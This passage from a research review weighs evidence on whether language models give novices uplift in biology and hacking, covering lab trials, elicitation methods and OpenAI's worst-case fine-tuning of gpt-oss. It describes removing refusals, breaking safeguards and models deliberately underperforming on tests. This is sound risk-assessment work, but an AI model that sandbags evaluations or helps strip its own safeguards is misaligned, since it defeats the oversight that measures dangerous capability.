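A University of Oxford trial found a much wider gap in medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a person with symptoms, drawn from ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use.

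| | Models alone (average) | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the comparison group on either measure. In many conversations the model named a relevant condition, but the participant left it out of the final answer. Participants also often described the symptoms to the model incompletely.

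That second problem may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' biology study could paste a complete, expert-written question into the chat. Participants in the Oxford trial had to decide which details to pass on, and often failed at this step, while the models working alone received the whole scenario. An attacker would also lack a ready-made question, so the gap between novices and models on the biology tests may understate how far a novice would fall short of the model on a real problem.

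The Oxford trial is also a limited guide to what attackers could gain. Its participants were members of the public dealing with an imaginary illness in a short conversation. They had little reason to keep asking, and the models were older than those in the biology study. A person who spends weeks on a project would presumably learn to describe it better. But the trial used random assignment and had a far larger sample than the biology study, so it is good evidence that a model can score very high alone without measurably helping its users.

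### Would a skilled user match the model?

On questions like those in the biology study, someone who is skilled with AI but knows no biology should be able to get close to the best model's score. They could look up which model does best on published tests, paste in the question and submit its answer. On the molecular biology test, they would score about 49% instead of 25%. This requires only the judgment to leave the model's answer unchanged, which many of the ten novices seem to have lacked.

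A skilled user might also score below the model. In the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, people with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Knowing the subject does not remove this problem. A confident virologist may overrule a correct answer because it contradicts what they learned years ago. Whether such mistakes lower the score more than the virologist's corrections raise it depends on how good the model is, as in the table of invented users.

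To do better than the model alone, a user has to add something. A specialist can correct some wrong answers. A user can also ask several models, or the same model several times, and investigate where the answers differ. Participants in the biology study could use either approach and had plenty of time, but most of them could not tell which of two conflicting answers was right. Users can also test an answer against something outside the model, which is easy with a computer program and slow with living cells. None of these methods requires a better model, so a persistent user could exceed the single-prompt scores in the table.

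The top half of the assisted novices averaged 50.3% on the tests that experts had also taken, but this figure is probably poor evidence of what the best users can do. The whole group averaged 27.0%, so the bottom half must have averaged only about 4% (2 × 27.0 − 50.3 = 3.7). People of varying skill would rarely divide so sharply. The calculation seems more likely to have separated answers that happened to be right from answers that happened to be wrong.

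Joe Torres, a researcher on the wet-lab trial, told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI has its greatest effect when used by experienced biologists or by "AI power users". Written tests would be an inexpensive way to start collecting it. Researchers could give one group of novices the same models as before, and tell a second group which model scores best and to accept its answer unless they find a specific error. If the second group came close to the model's own score, poor choice of model and misplaced doubt would explain most of the gap. A third group, made up of experienced AI users without biology training who could work however they liked, would show whether skill with AI lets such people outscore the model alone.

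## Whether the users or the models held back results in the wet-lab trial

A novice with AI can fail in the laboratory because they asked the model poor questions, the model gave poor answers, or they couldn't do the manual work. The cause matters for judging what an attacker could gain. Someone with more AI skill would have asked better questions, even of the models available in 2025. Poor answers become rarer as models improve, which helps unskilled users too. A lack of manual skill still holds people back when the questions or answers are better.

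In Active Site's trial, slightly fewer people completed the three central tasks with AI than without it (a risk ratio of 0.79). This main result can't show whether the users or the models held back performance, so researchers have had to look at single tasks, at how participants used the models, and at participants' transcripts and notebooks.

### A trial planned for much higher success rates

Hong and colleagues based the size of the trial on pilot runs, which led them to expect far more successes than they got. The table shows the assumed and observed success rates.

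| Task | Assumed without AI | Assumed with AI | Observed without AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (assembling DNA) | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the three rates assumed for participants without AI gives 13%. The planners used 18.8% because they expected people who did well at cell culture to do well at virus production too. To detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% with 90% probability, they needed about 75 people per arm.

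Their assumption about the success rate for cell culture without AI was nearly right. In the other two tasks, they expected more than three times as many successes without AI as there were. They also expected AI to help most with molecular cloning, by 27 percentage points, but that was the only task in which the AI arm did worse, by a small margin.

Because so few people finished, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Starting from a success rate of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.4% and 17.5%. If AI had nearly doubled the share of people who finished, a trial like this one would therefore have missed the effect about two times in three.

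The estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 comes from a statistical model that pools all five tasks. In outline, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + \theta_i + \beta_j x_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that participant $i$ completes task $j$, $\alpha_j$ is how easy the task is, $\theta_i$ is how able the participant is, and $x_i$ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for everyone else. The effect of AI, $\beta_j$, can differ from task to task. But the model treats the five effects as related, so the tasks that many people finished also inform the estimate for the tasks that few people finished.

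The 95% interval for the risk ratio on a typical task starts at 0.74, so AI may have reduced success, but the estimated probability that it helps is 85.5%. For the three central tasks together, the estimated risk ratio is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Hong and colleagues added this analysis because low completion rates had weakened their planned analysis, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a planned one.

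Pooling works best if AI affects all the tasks in a similar way, which may not have been true in this trial. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of those without. In molecular cloning, the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, and Hong and colleagues report that they frequently got these wrong. Averaging the results of a task with good advice and a task with bad advice gives a poor estimate of AI's effect on either one, and an even poorer estimate of its effect once the bad advice improves.

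### How participants used the models

People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most of them used the models. But use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person (a token is a word or part of a word). Some participants presumably had much less help than others, although all of them count equally as people with AI.

The best-known sign of poor use, the 40% of the AI arm recorded as never uploading an image, may be overstated. Hong and colleagues could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, so some of the 40% may have sent images to Claude.

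Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration. Hong and colleagues infer that the models were not meeting practical needs, because general difficulty would have affected both arms. But people who ask vague questions also get disappointing answers, and may blame the model.

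Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. That fits the idea that beginners learn manual work better by watching somebody do it. It also suggests a limit that better prompts would not have removed, because a text model cannot demonstrate manual technique, such as how hard to squeeze.

Hong and colleagues think using the models effectively may take more prompting skill than participants had or could develop from four hours of training. Nobody has a tested way to teach that skill for a newly released model. Righetti's account of the trial for METR (2026) lists teaching novices to draw out what new models can do as one of the challenges for future trials.

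### Heavier users did not clearly do better

If participants had used AI too little, those who used it more should have succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues tested this for cell culture, the only one of the three central tasks that enough people finished. They expressed the result as an odds ratio per standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical participant is from the average. The third column of the table applies each ratio to the AI arm's success rate of 68.8%.

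| What differs by one standard deviation | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Success rate this implies, starting from 68.8% |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens per session | 1.39 (0.71 to 2.73) | 75% (61% to 86%) |
| More images uploaded | 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52) | 68% (57% to 77%) |
| More AI experience before the trial, by the participant's own account | 0.78 (0.46 to 1.31) | 63% (50% to 74%) |
| Better score on a reasoning test | 1.84 (0.94 to 3.62) | 80% (67% to 89%) |

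None of these results is statistically significant within the AI arm alone, but the amount of use may still have made a difference. The data are compatible with a rise from 69% to 86% for one standard deviation of extra use, and also with a fall.

The row on earlier experience shows no sign that a lack of AI skill held users back. If it had, participants with more AI experience should have done better with AI, but the estimate is below 1. In the internet-only arm, where such experience could hardly matter, it is 1.35. The uncertainty is large, though, and people are poor judges of their own experience.

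Reasoning ability is the one trait that did predict success when Hong and colleagues combined the arms, and it mattered about as much with AI as without it. On this task, AI doesn't seem to have made up for differences in general ability. (Participants took the reasoning test at the end of the trial, and 26 of the 153 did not take it, so the people who dropped out are probably underrepresented.)

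### Why the amount of use is a poor measure of skill

People who run into trouble may ask more questions, and that can completely hide a benefit from asking. Suppose half the participants are quick learners and half are strugglers. With light use of AI, 80% of the quick learners and 50% of the strugglers succeed. Heavy use adds 15 percentage points for everybody. Because strugglers have more to ask, three-quarters of them use AI heavily, compared with a quarter of the quick learners. The success rates of heavy and light users are then

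$$\text{heavy: } 0.75 \times 0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.95 = 72.5\%$$

$$\text{light: } 0.25 \times 0.50 + 0.75 \times 0.80 = 72.5\%$$

An analyst would see no relationship between use and results, although heavy use helped everyone. Heavy use could also look more helpful than it was, because diligent people may both ask more questions and do better for reasons unrelated to AI. To measure the effect of heavier use, researchers would have to assign it at random, as they did with access to AI.

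The number of tokens measures how much participants and models wrote, not how well participants asked. A participant who pastes in an entire manual and gets a long, useless reply uses far more tokens than a more skilled one who describes a failed experiment in three precise sentences and solves the problem.

Skilful prompting may have added little in cell culture, because the models gave adequate instructions for it. It should matter more on tasks where the accuracy of a model's answer depends on what the user tells it. Molecular cloning appeared to be such a task, but only 12 people in the AI arm completed it, too few for the same analysis.

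### Where the AI arm failed in molecular cloning

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND addressed this gap in a reanalysis titled *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the trial's records to reconstruct what each participant had done, and read the participants' conversations with the models. They started with a step in molecular cloning that requires no manual skill. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a supplied set and a method for joining them.

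The researchers picked this step because everything later in the task depended on it and the laboratory notebooks showed who had got it right. It could also be solved on paper, and they expected a model to solve it if the user gave it enough context.

In the original trial data, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested any materials appeared to have requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, which made it seem that the other 44 had failed during the lab work.

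That conclusion was mostly wrong. Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of them correct, and according to the notebooks they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore classified people by what they had used in their last attempt. The 77 people in the AI arm divide as follows.

| Outcome in the AI arm | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 |
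| Used the right fragments with the wrong method | 4 |
| Made workable choices but did not complete the task | 17 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

In the laboratory, 31 people followed a plan that could not have worked, however well they carried it out. Only 29 had a real chance of success, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The success rate in the original data was 12 of 56, or 21%.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate for the hands-on part "could be as high as 41%", and they are right to be cautious, because people who worked out the right fragments may also have been more careful at the bench. The 31 might have done worse than 41% even with a good plan, and nobody can find out now. We can still use the trial to estimate a rough range for how much the wrong choices lowered the success rate. In the internet-only arm, 14 of 76 people (18%) completed the task.

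| If the 31 had made workable choices, and this share of them had then succeeded | People completing the task, of 77 | Share of the AI arm | Risk ratio against the internet-only arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16% | 0.85 |
| 20% | About 18 | 24% | 1.28 |
| 41% | About 25 | 32% | 1.75 |

Correct advice at this one step could thus have turned the AI arm's slight disadvantage into a clear advantage. It could not have produced a result close to the 85.5% that the planners had assumed, since two-thirds of the AI arm fails even in the last row.

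These figures explain failures in the AI arm better than they explain the lack of uplift. People without AI had to choose fragments too, and some must have chosen badly. AI would still have produced uplift if it had led to fewer bad choices than the internet did. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. But that comparison uses the same lenient count that made 56 of 60 look successful. A fair comparison would apply the stricter count to the notebooks of both arms.

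The reanalysis weakens the argument that AI failed to help because biology depends on tacit knowledge, since choosing fragments takes more reasoning than manual skill. The finding suits SecureBio's position on tacit knowledge, but the count is based on what participants wrote down at the time, not on anyone's judgment of their dexterity. The sceptics still have some support, because 17 of the 29 people with workable choices failed. Some may have run out of time or received bad advice at a later step, and others presumably could not do the manual work well enough.

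### Wrong advice or poor questions?

A lab notebook shows that a participant used the wrong fragments, but not whether the participant or the model made the mistake. The model may have recommended the wrong fragments, or the participant may have ignored correct advice. The participant may also have left important details out of the question, and the model may have given a reasonable answer to what it was asked.

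The transcripts suggest that the models did a good deal to hold back results. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Torres, who worked on the original trial, had told Hindustan Times in May 2026 that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The two accounts agree, but they draw on the same participants, so neither independently confirms the other.

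Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The newer models may know more biology, or they may be better at handling bad questions, for instance by asking for missing information. In the second case, a skilled user could have got the right answer from the older models, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the older models weren't good enough.

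Some invented accuracy figures show which test would separate the two.

| Who is asked, and how | If the old model was too weak | If the questions were too poor |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model, participants' own prompts | 40% | 40% |
| 2025 model, an expert's prompts | 45% | 90% |
| 2026 model, participants' own prompts | 90% | 90% |

The results for participants' own prompts are the same in both columns, whether they used the old model or the new one. Researchers can tell whether the model or the user was weak only by giving the original models well-written prompts.

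In the reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues say that the mid-2025 models performed "much less robustly on low-quality prompts" than the 2026 models do. If the older models depended more on the quality of the question, at least some participants could have got better answers by asking better questions. The evidence therefore suggests that both the models and the users held back results, since the models made mistakes even when asked well and made more when asked badly. It doesn't show how many of the 31 people with unworkable plans would have produced workable ones with better prompts. If only 3 would have, the trial came close to showing what these models could do for anyone without training in biology, but if 25 would have, it badly understated what a skilled user could have achieved.

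If a molecular biologist writes the better prompts, the biologist may supply the insight that the novice lacked, and the result shows what specialists could get from the model. A fairer test of skill with AI would give the participants' problem to someone who knows AI well but knows no biology.

### What the Los Alamos pilot adds

The Los Alamos pilot unintentionally made up for part of the users' difficulty in getting help from the model. When volunteers were stuck, the experts' help included assistance with writing another prompt, without explicitly leading them to the next step. Romero-Severson and colleagues also encouraged the AI arm to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, in which the model searches the web at length before it answers.

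On the first attempt, most of the AI arm's lead came from the second day of work, which three of five completed with AI and one of four without it. These numbers are too small to rule out most explanations, and the experts helped both arms. The volunteers said the model's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed the work down, a problem that prompt training might solve.

The most useful part of Romero-Severson and colleagues' pilot here may be its advice to divide a task into segments that every participant attempts, including those who failed the previous segment. In Active Site's trial, that would have meant giving the right fragments to the 31 people who had chosen the wrong ones and measuring how many could finish. Rodriguez and colleagues could only put bounds on that number.

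### What a skilled user could have gained in 2025

If poor questions caused most of the bad plans in molecular cloning, an attacker who was very good with AI but had no laboratory training would probably have made workable choices with the same models. Their chance of completing the task might then have been close to 41%, compared with 16% for the AI arm as a whole. In that case, the trial greatly understated the available uplift, at least for this task.

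If the models held back the results, better-worded prompts would have helped less. But a skilled user can sometimes get good results from unreliable models by comparing their answers. Participants could use models from three companies. Suppose each company's model is right half the time, its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, and the models make their mistakes independently. Then at least two of the three agree in about 57% of cases, and their shared answer is right about 87% of the time. A user who knows no biology could therefore get fairly reliable answers by acting only when at least two models agree.

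Real models' errors are unlikely to be as independent as in this example, because the models learn from much of the same text and may well make the same mistakes. The more errors they share, the fewer a user can catch by comparing their answers. Still, the example shows that someone might have used the models well even though they gave wrong answers.

The reanalysis matters less for a trained molecular biologist, who could choose the fragments without help. The models' advice on that step, right or wrong, would have made little difference. Any gain for specialists from the 2025 models would have come from help with other steps or from saved time, and this trial measured neither for specialists.

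Manual work would have limited an untrained attacker in any case. If all 31 people had made workable choices and then done as well as the other 29, the number who completed molecular cloning would have roughly doubled. If the share who completed all three central tasks had also doubled, it would have been about 11%, still far below the 27% that experts and forecasters had predicted.

### What changes with current models

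If the models' errors held participants back, rather than the participants' poor questions, the trial is more reassuring about the risk in 2025 and less reassuring about the risk today. Novices can overcome the models' errors just by waiting for a better model, whereas learning to ask better questions takes effort. Torres told Hindustan Times in May 2026 that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but incorrect sequences than the ones his team had tested.

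If current models also cope better with bad questions, AI skill should matter less than it did. Uplift would rise for everyone, but more for ordinary novices, because skilled users already knew how to avoid some of the old models' mistakes. Compared with the 2025 trial, a trial that gave 2026 models to ordinary recruits would then be a better guide to what an AI-skilled attacker without laboratory training could do. This applies only to problems that the new models solve reliably. On harder problems, which they get right some of the time, skill with AI should still make a large difference.

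The reanalysis gives reason to expect more uplift if the trial is repeated, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that future studies could find it. How much more is uncertain, because the figures in the reanalysis come from a step that participants did on paper. A model that always picks the right fragments may still be unable to explain why cells are dying. With better plans, more people would reach the hands-on part of the task, and the trial would provide more evidence of how much models can help there.

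No public wet-lab trial of novices appears to have reported results with 2026 models. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating its study as models and users change, and Hindustan Times reported that the group had scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI multiplied success by five. Starting from the internet-only arm's 6.6%, about one novice in three would then complete the central tasks. The forecasters associated such a result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

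## What maximal elicitation shows and what it leaves out

In maximal elicitation, skilled staff rather than recruits prompt the model, trying to get the best performance it can give. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the slightly lower aim of putting in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. It says nobody knows how much effort is enough, because someone can always find another way to raise the score.

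The effort can matter a great deal. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which good elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute.)

### The steps, and who else could take them

Testers start with a version of the model that does not refuse, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and a model can score zero on questions it is able to answer. For example, the released version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 0 on a set of long questions about biological threats, while a version OpenAI had trained to answer them beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

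Developers can make versions of their own models that don't refuse, but an attacker has to get hold of one. This is easy for open-weight models, since people have already published such versions of several. For closed models, the effort varies. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, testers had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tried, but the expert effort this took differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

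Next, testers improve the instructions by asking the model to plan, split the task into parts and reason for longer before it answers. This takes very little effort, and a software engineer who knows no biology could do most of it. But testers can compare two sets of instructions by running both on questions with known answers, while an attacker with a real problem has no known answers to check against. A virologist could probably tell from the replies which wording works better, but the engineer might have to rely on published tests and hope that the results apply to the real problem.

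Testers then give the model tools, such as web search, databases and programs it can run, along with scaffolding that organizes the work. AISI found that models given web search and biological software could locate DNA sequences online from a general description but still struggled to put the pieces in the right order. An attacker needs programming skill to set up such tools and scaffolding, or a public framework of the kind that hackers already use.

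Testers also let the model try the same task several times. They may count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, take the most common answer, or have the model choose among its own answers. Even ten attempts at a written question are cheap, but it is harder for an attacker to know which one to use.

Finally, testers can train the model further on the subject. Anyone who has the weights can do this, but the cost varies widely. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) substantially improved a hacking agent with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which would cost $80 even at $10 an hour. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions. Suitable training data may be harder to obtain than computing time, because someone who knows the subject has to choose or write it.

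This training only has to happen once, because weights can be copied. A person who cannot train a model might therefore use one trained by someone else, who may have had a harmless purpose.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and computer hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars.

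The researchers trained the model until it almost never refused, and found that this need not reduce its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer questions. This included exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the task on which early tests had shown it to be furthest behind experts. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to get a hidden piece of text out of a deliberately vulnerable system.

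OpenAI compared the result with its closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The expert baselines come from biologists with PhDs, except on the long questions, where OpenAI describes its baseline only as approximate.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Against the experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
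| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

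SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the specially trained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

A company could describe the same test result as better or worse than experts, depending on the baseline it chose. On the multiple-choice test, the experts' most common answers together score 80%, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat the individual score, but none reached the combined score.

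After the extra training, the model's score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed 3 points below o3's. On five longer exercises in a simulated network, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses that training on hacking challenges did not fix, such as losing track of time or giving up on a promising approach.

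OpenAI concluded that the specially trained model was still below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI based its conclusion mainly on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The new model was mostly no better than o3.

This relies heavily on one earlier judgment. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, notes that o3 had exceeded expert baselines on three of four biology tests and was close to the threshold. The exception was ProtocolQA, though o3 also fell short on the new set of unpublished protocols. Ho and Berg's doubts about ProtocolQA therefore bear on OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for High in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how much each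 test counted.

The comparison with other open-weight models is more robust in one respect. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same special training, so they probably understated what an attacker could get from them and overstated how much gpt-oss adds to the danger. Such comparisons can still miss a gradual rise in capability, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If five releases in a row each beat the best existing model by 4 points, none looks like a large step, but the best downloadable model has improved by 20 points.

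Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The ICLR abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* makes the stronger claim that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. Because the tests measured scores, this claim also depends on how scores relate to harm.

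Few developers of open-weight models test them this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for such models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

Steph Guerra of RAND described the open-weight models her team had tested as "quite comparable" to frontier models, but she gave no scores, so they may still lag. AISI's trends report, citing outside data, put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. If the lag stays that short, the capabilities that skilled testers can elicit from a leading closed model today roughly indicate what people will be able to download within a year. Guerra points out that once people can download a model, its developer can no longer enforce any restrictions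 on it.

### How much better elicitation raises scores

Most measurements come from science questions and hacking exercises that a computer can grade. The first four rows below come from OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b. The last two come from *Cyber-Zero* (2025), which trained a much smaller model on synthetic records of hacking challenges.

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
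| High instead of low reasoning effort | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| High instead of low reasoning effort | Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| Tools added at high effort | GPQA Diamond | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Tools added at high effort | Humanity's Last Exam | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| Training on hacking tasks | NYU CTF Bench, one attempt | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| A second attempt by the trained model | NYU CTF Bench | 7.7% | 9.6% |

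On the two sets of science questions, more reasoning raised the GPQA Diamond score by 13 points, or a fifth, and nearly tripled the Humanity's Last Exam score, a gain of about 10 points. It is hard to say where reasoning helped more, because the first gain is larger in points and the second is larger relative to the starting score. Tools made a clear difference on one test and almost none on the other.

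Wei and colleagues let an agent make more attempts, take more steps in each attempt, revise its own prompts after failing, train on its own successes and redesign its own workflow. They report a relative improvement of more than 40% on challenges from a competition for high school students. A relative gain of 40% could take a score from 50% to 70% or from 5% to 7%. The agent had no help from a stronger model or outside knowledge, so an attacker who knew little about hacking could in principle copy most of the approach.

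AISI found that scaffolding mattered most in late 2024, when the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of software engineering tasks by almost 40%. Historically, a new model with only basic scaffolding did not match the previous generation's best agent. This supports Righetti's concern that a model tested at release may later become more useful without changing. The gap between the best scaffolds and basic scaffolding has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether newer models need less scaffolding, the test has become too easy, or scaffold builders have yet to catch up.

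Larger budgets help too, but with diminishing returns. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), raising the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes per task improved success substantially, and raising it from 60 to 90 minutes added less. Giving failed agents feedback and a fresh attempt raised success by another 5 to 7 points. The ranking of models also depended on the spending budget: Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly when it was small but could come first when it was large enough.

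Other experiments found almost no gain from larger budgets. In *CTFExplorer* (2026), the share of targets solved stayed between 55.0% and 62.5% despite large changes in the budget and the number of agents. Agents that started from a wrong idea tended to use the extra resources to pursue it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested other models and found that success on Cybench rose with spending, though unevenly. In the same paper, more expensive runs did not reliably do better on a set of defensive tasks.

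Readers therefore need to know the budget used to obtain a score. *CT0* (2026) points out that the best of several attempts is not comparable with a single attempt. OpenAI reports its hacking results as the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a score of 50% would mean a success rate of 5.6% per attempt, because 1 − 0.944¹² is about 0.5.

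For biology, the best evidence is still OpenAI's study, which suggests that the cheaper steps matter most. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding web search. Taking the most common of several answers did not help on the multiple-choice test. If other models behave the same way, an attacker who downloads a model that doesn't refuse and connects it to the web may have most of what a budget of millions would buy, at least on written tests. The attacker could fall further short than this, because OpenAI also trained its model to search well.

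### What ten attempts are worth

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 20% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that ten attempts include at least one correct answer is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10} = 1-0.107 \approx 0.89$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and is asked ten times independently. A tester with an answer key can record a success if any of the ten answers is right, which happens 89% of the time. A user without the key has ten answers, of which two are right on average. If the user picks one at random, it is right 20% of the time, the same as if the user had asked once.

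Most users can check answers to some extent. Let $t$ be the chance that a right answer passes the user's check and $f$ the chance that a wrong one does. A user who reads the answers in order and acts on the first that passes will act on a right one with probability

$$P = \frac{0.2t}{0.2t+0.8f}\,\Big[1-(1-0.2t-0.8f)^{10}\Big]$$

The fraction is the share of passing answers that are correct, and the number in brackets is the chance that at least one of the ten answers passes. The users in the table are invented.

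| User | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Chance of acting on a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a perfect check | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| Specialist | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Novice | 90% | 50% | 31% |
| Cannot tell at all | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Wei and colleagues explain that hackers often have a nearly perfect check on their attempts, because they know when they have broken in or decrypted a message. They can retry freely on their own copy of a program, but a live system may lock the account or alert its owner after a few failures. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the specially trained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They consider that feasible for a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws, but likely to deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

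In biology, the final check on a model's answer is often an experiment, which can fail even when the answer is correct. If the model answers correctly 20% of the time and the user can make a correct answer work only half the time, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, but each may require a separate experiment.

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent either. To allow for this, Wallace and colleagues use the formula

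$$\text{chance of at least one success in } k \text{ attempts} = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt and $\alpha$ describes how much the attempts resemble one another. When $\alpha$ is 1 they are independent. With $p$ at 20% and $\alpha$ at 0.5, ten attempts give a 51% chance instead of 89%, and it takes 100 attempts to get back to 89%.

A model can also score 20% on a whole test by always getting the same fifth of the questions right and the rest wrong. Ten attempts at each question would then leave its score at 20%. Taking the most common answer also fails when the model often repeats the same mistake. If it gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the most common answer will nearly always be the wrong one.

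### Why the best score may be too low or too high

Testers can miss a technique that works. OpenAI called its study an estimate of the worst case, but Wallace and colleagues, who ran it, list several things that might have raised the scores, including more varied training data, better scaffolding and a combination of several models. They also did not train the model further on the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Doing so might not have helped much, since a comparison with a similar model suggested that the filtering had made little difference, but nobody tested it. AISI likewise says that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

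Attackers may also have more time. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep working on it for years, whereas OpenAI asked METR to recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in all, and OpenAI acted on 11.

A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly, and a test with one simple prompt does not guard against this. AISI found that models could sometimes do badly on purpose when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Google DeepMind regards active elicitation as a way to check for hidden ability. Further training should help in particular, because it rewards correct answers and makes it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose.

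Other features of elicitation raise the score above what most attackers could achieve. OpenAI used its best internal training methods and data it had developed with biosecurity specialists. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Google DeepMind thinks that putting more effort into testing than any attacker would is likely too conservative, because the extra work could do more for safety elsewhere.

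The two errors apply to different attackers, so they don't cancel out. For example, testers might get a model to score 60% when the most anyone could get from it is 75%. If a lone programmer could get 45% and a well-funded laboratory 70%, the testers' result would overstate what the programmer could do and understate what the laboratory could do. AISI suggests relating elicitation to different attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing, which a single best score can't do.

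### From a high score to a working experiment

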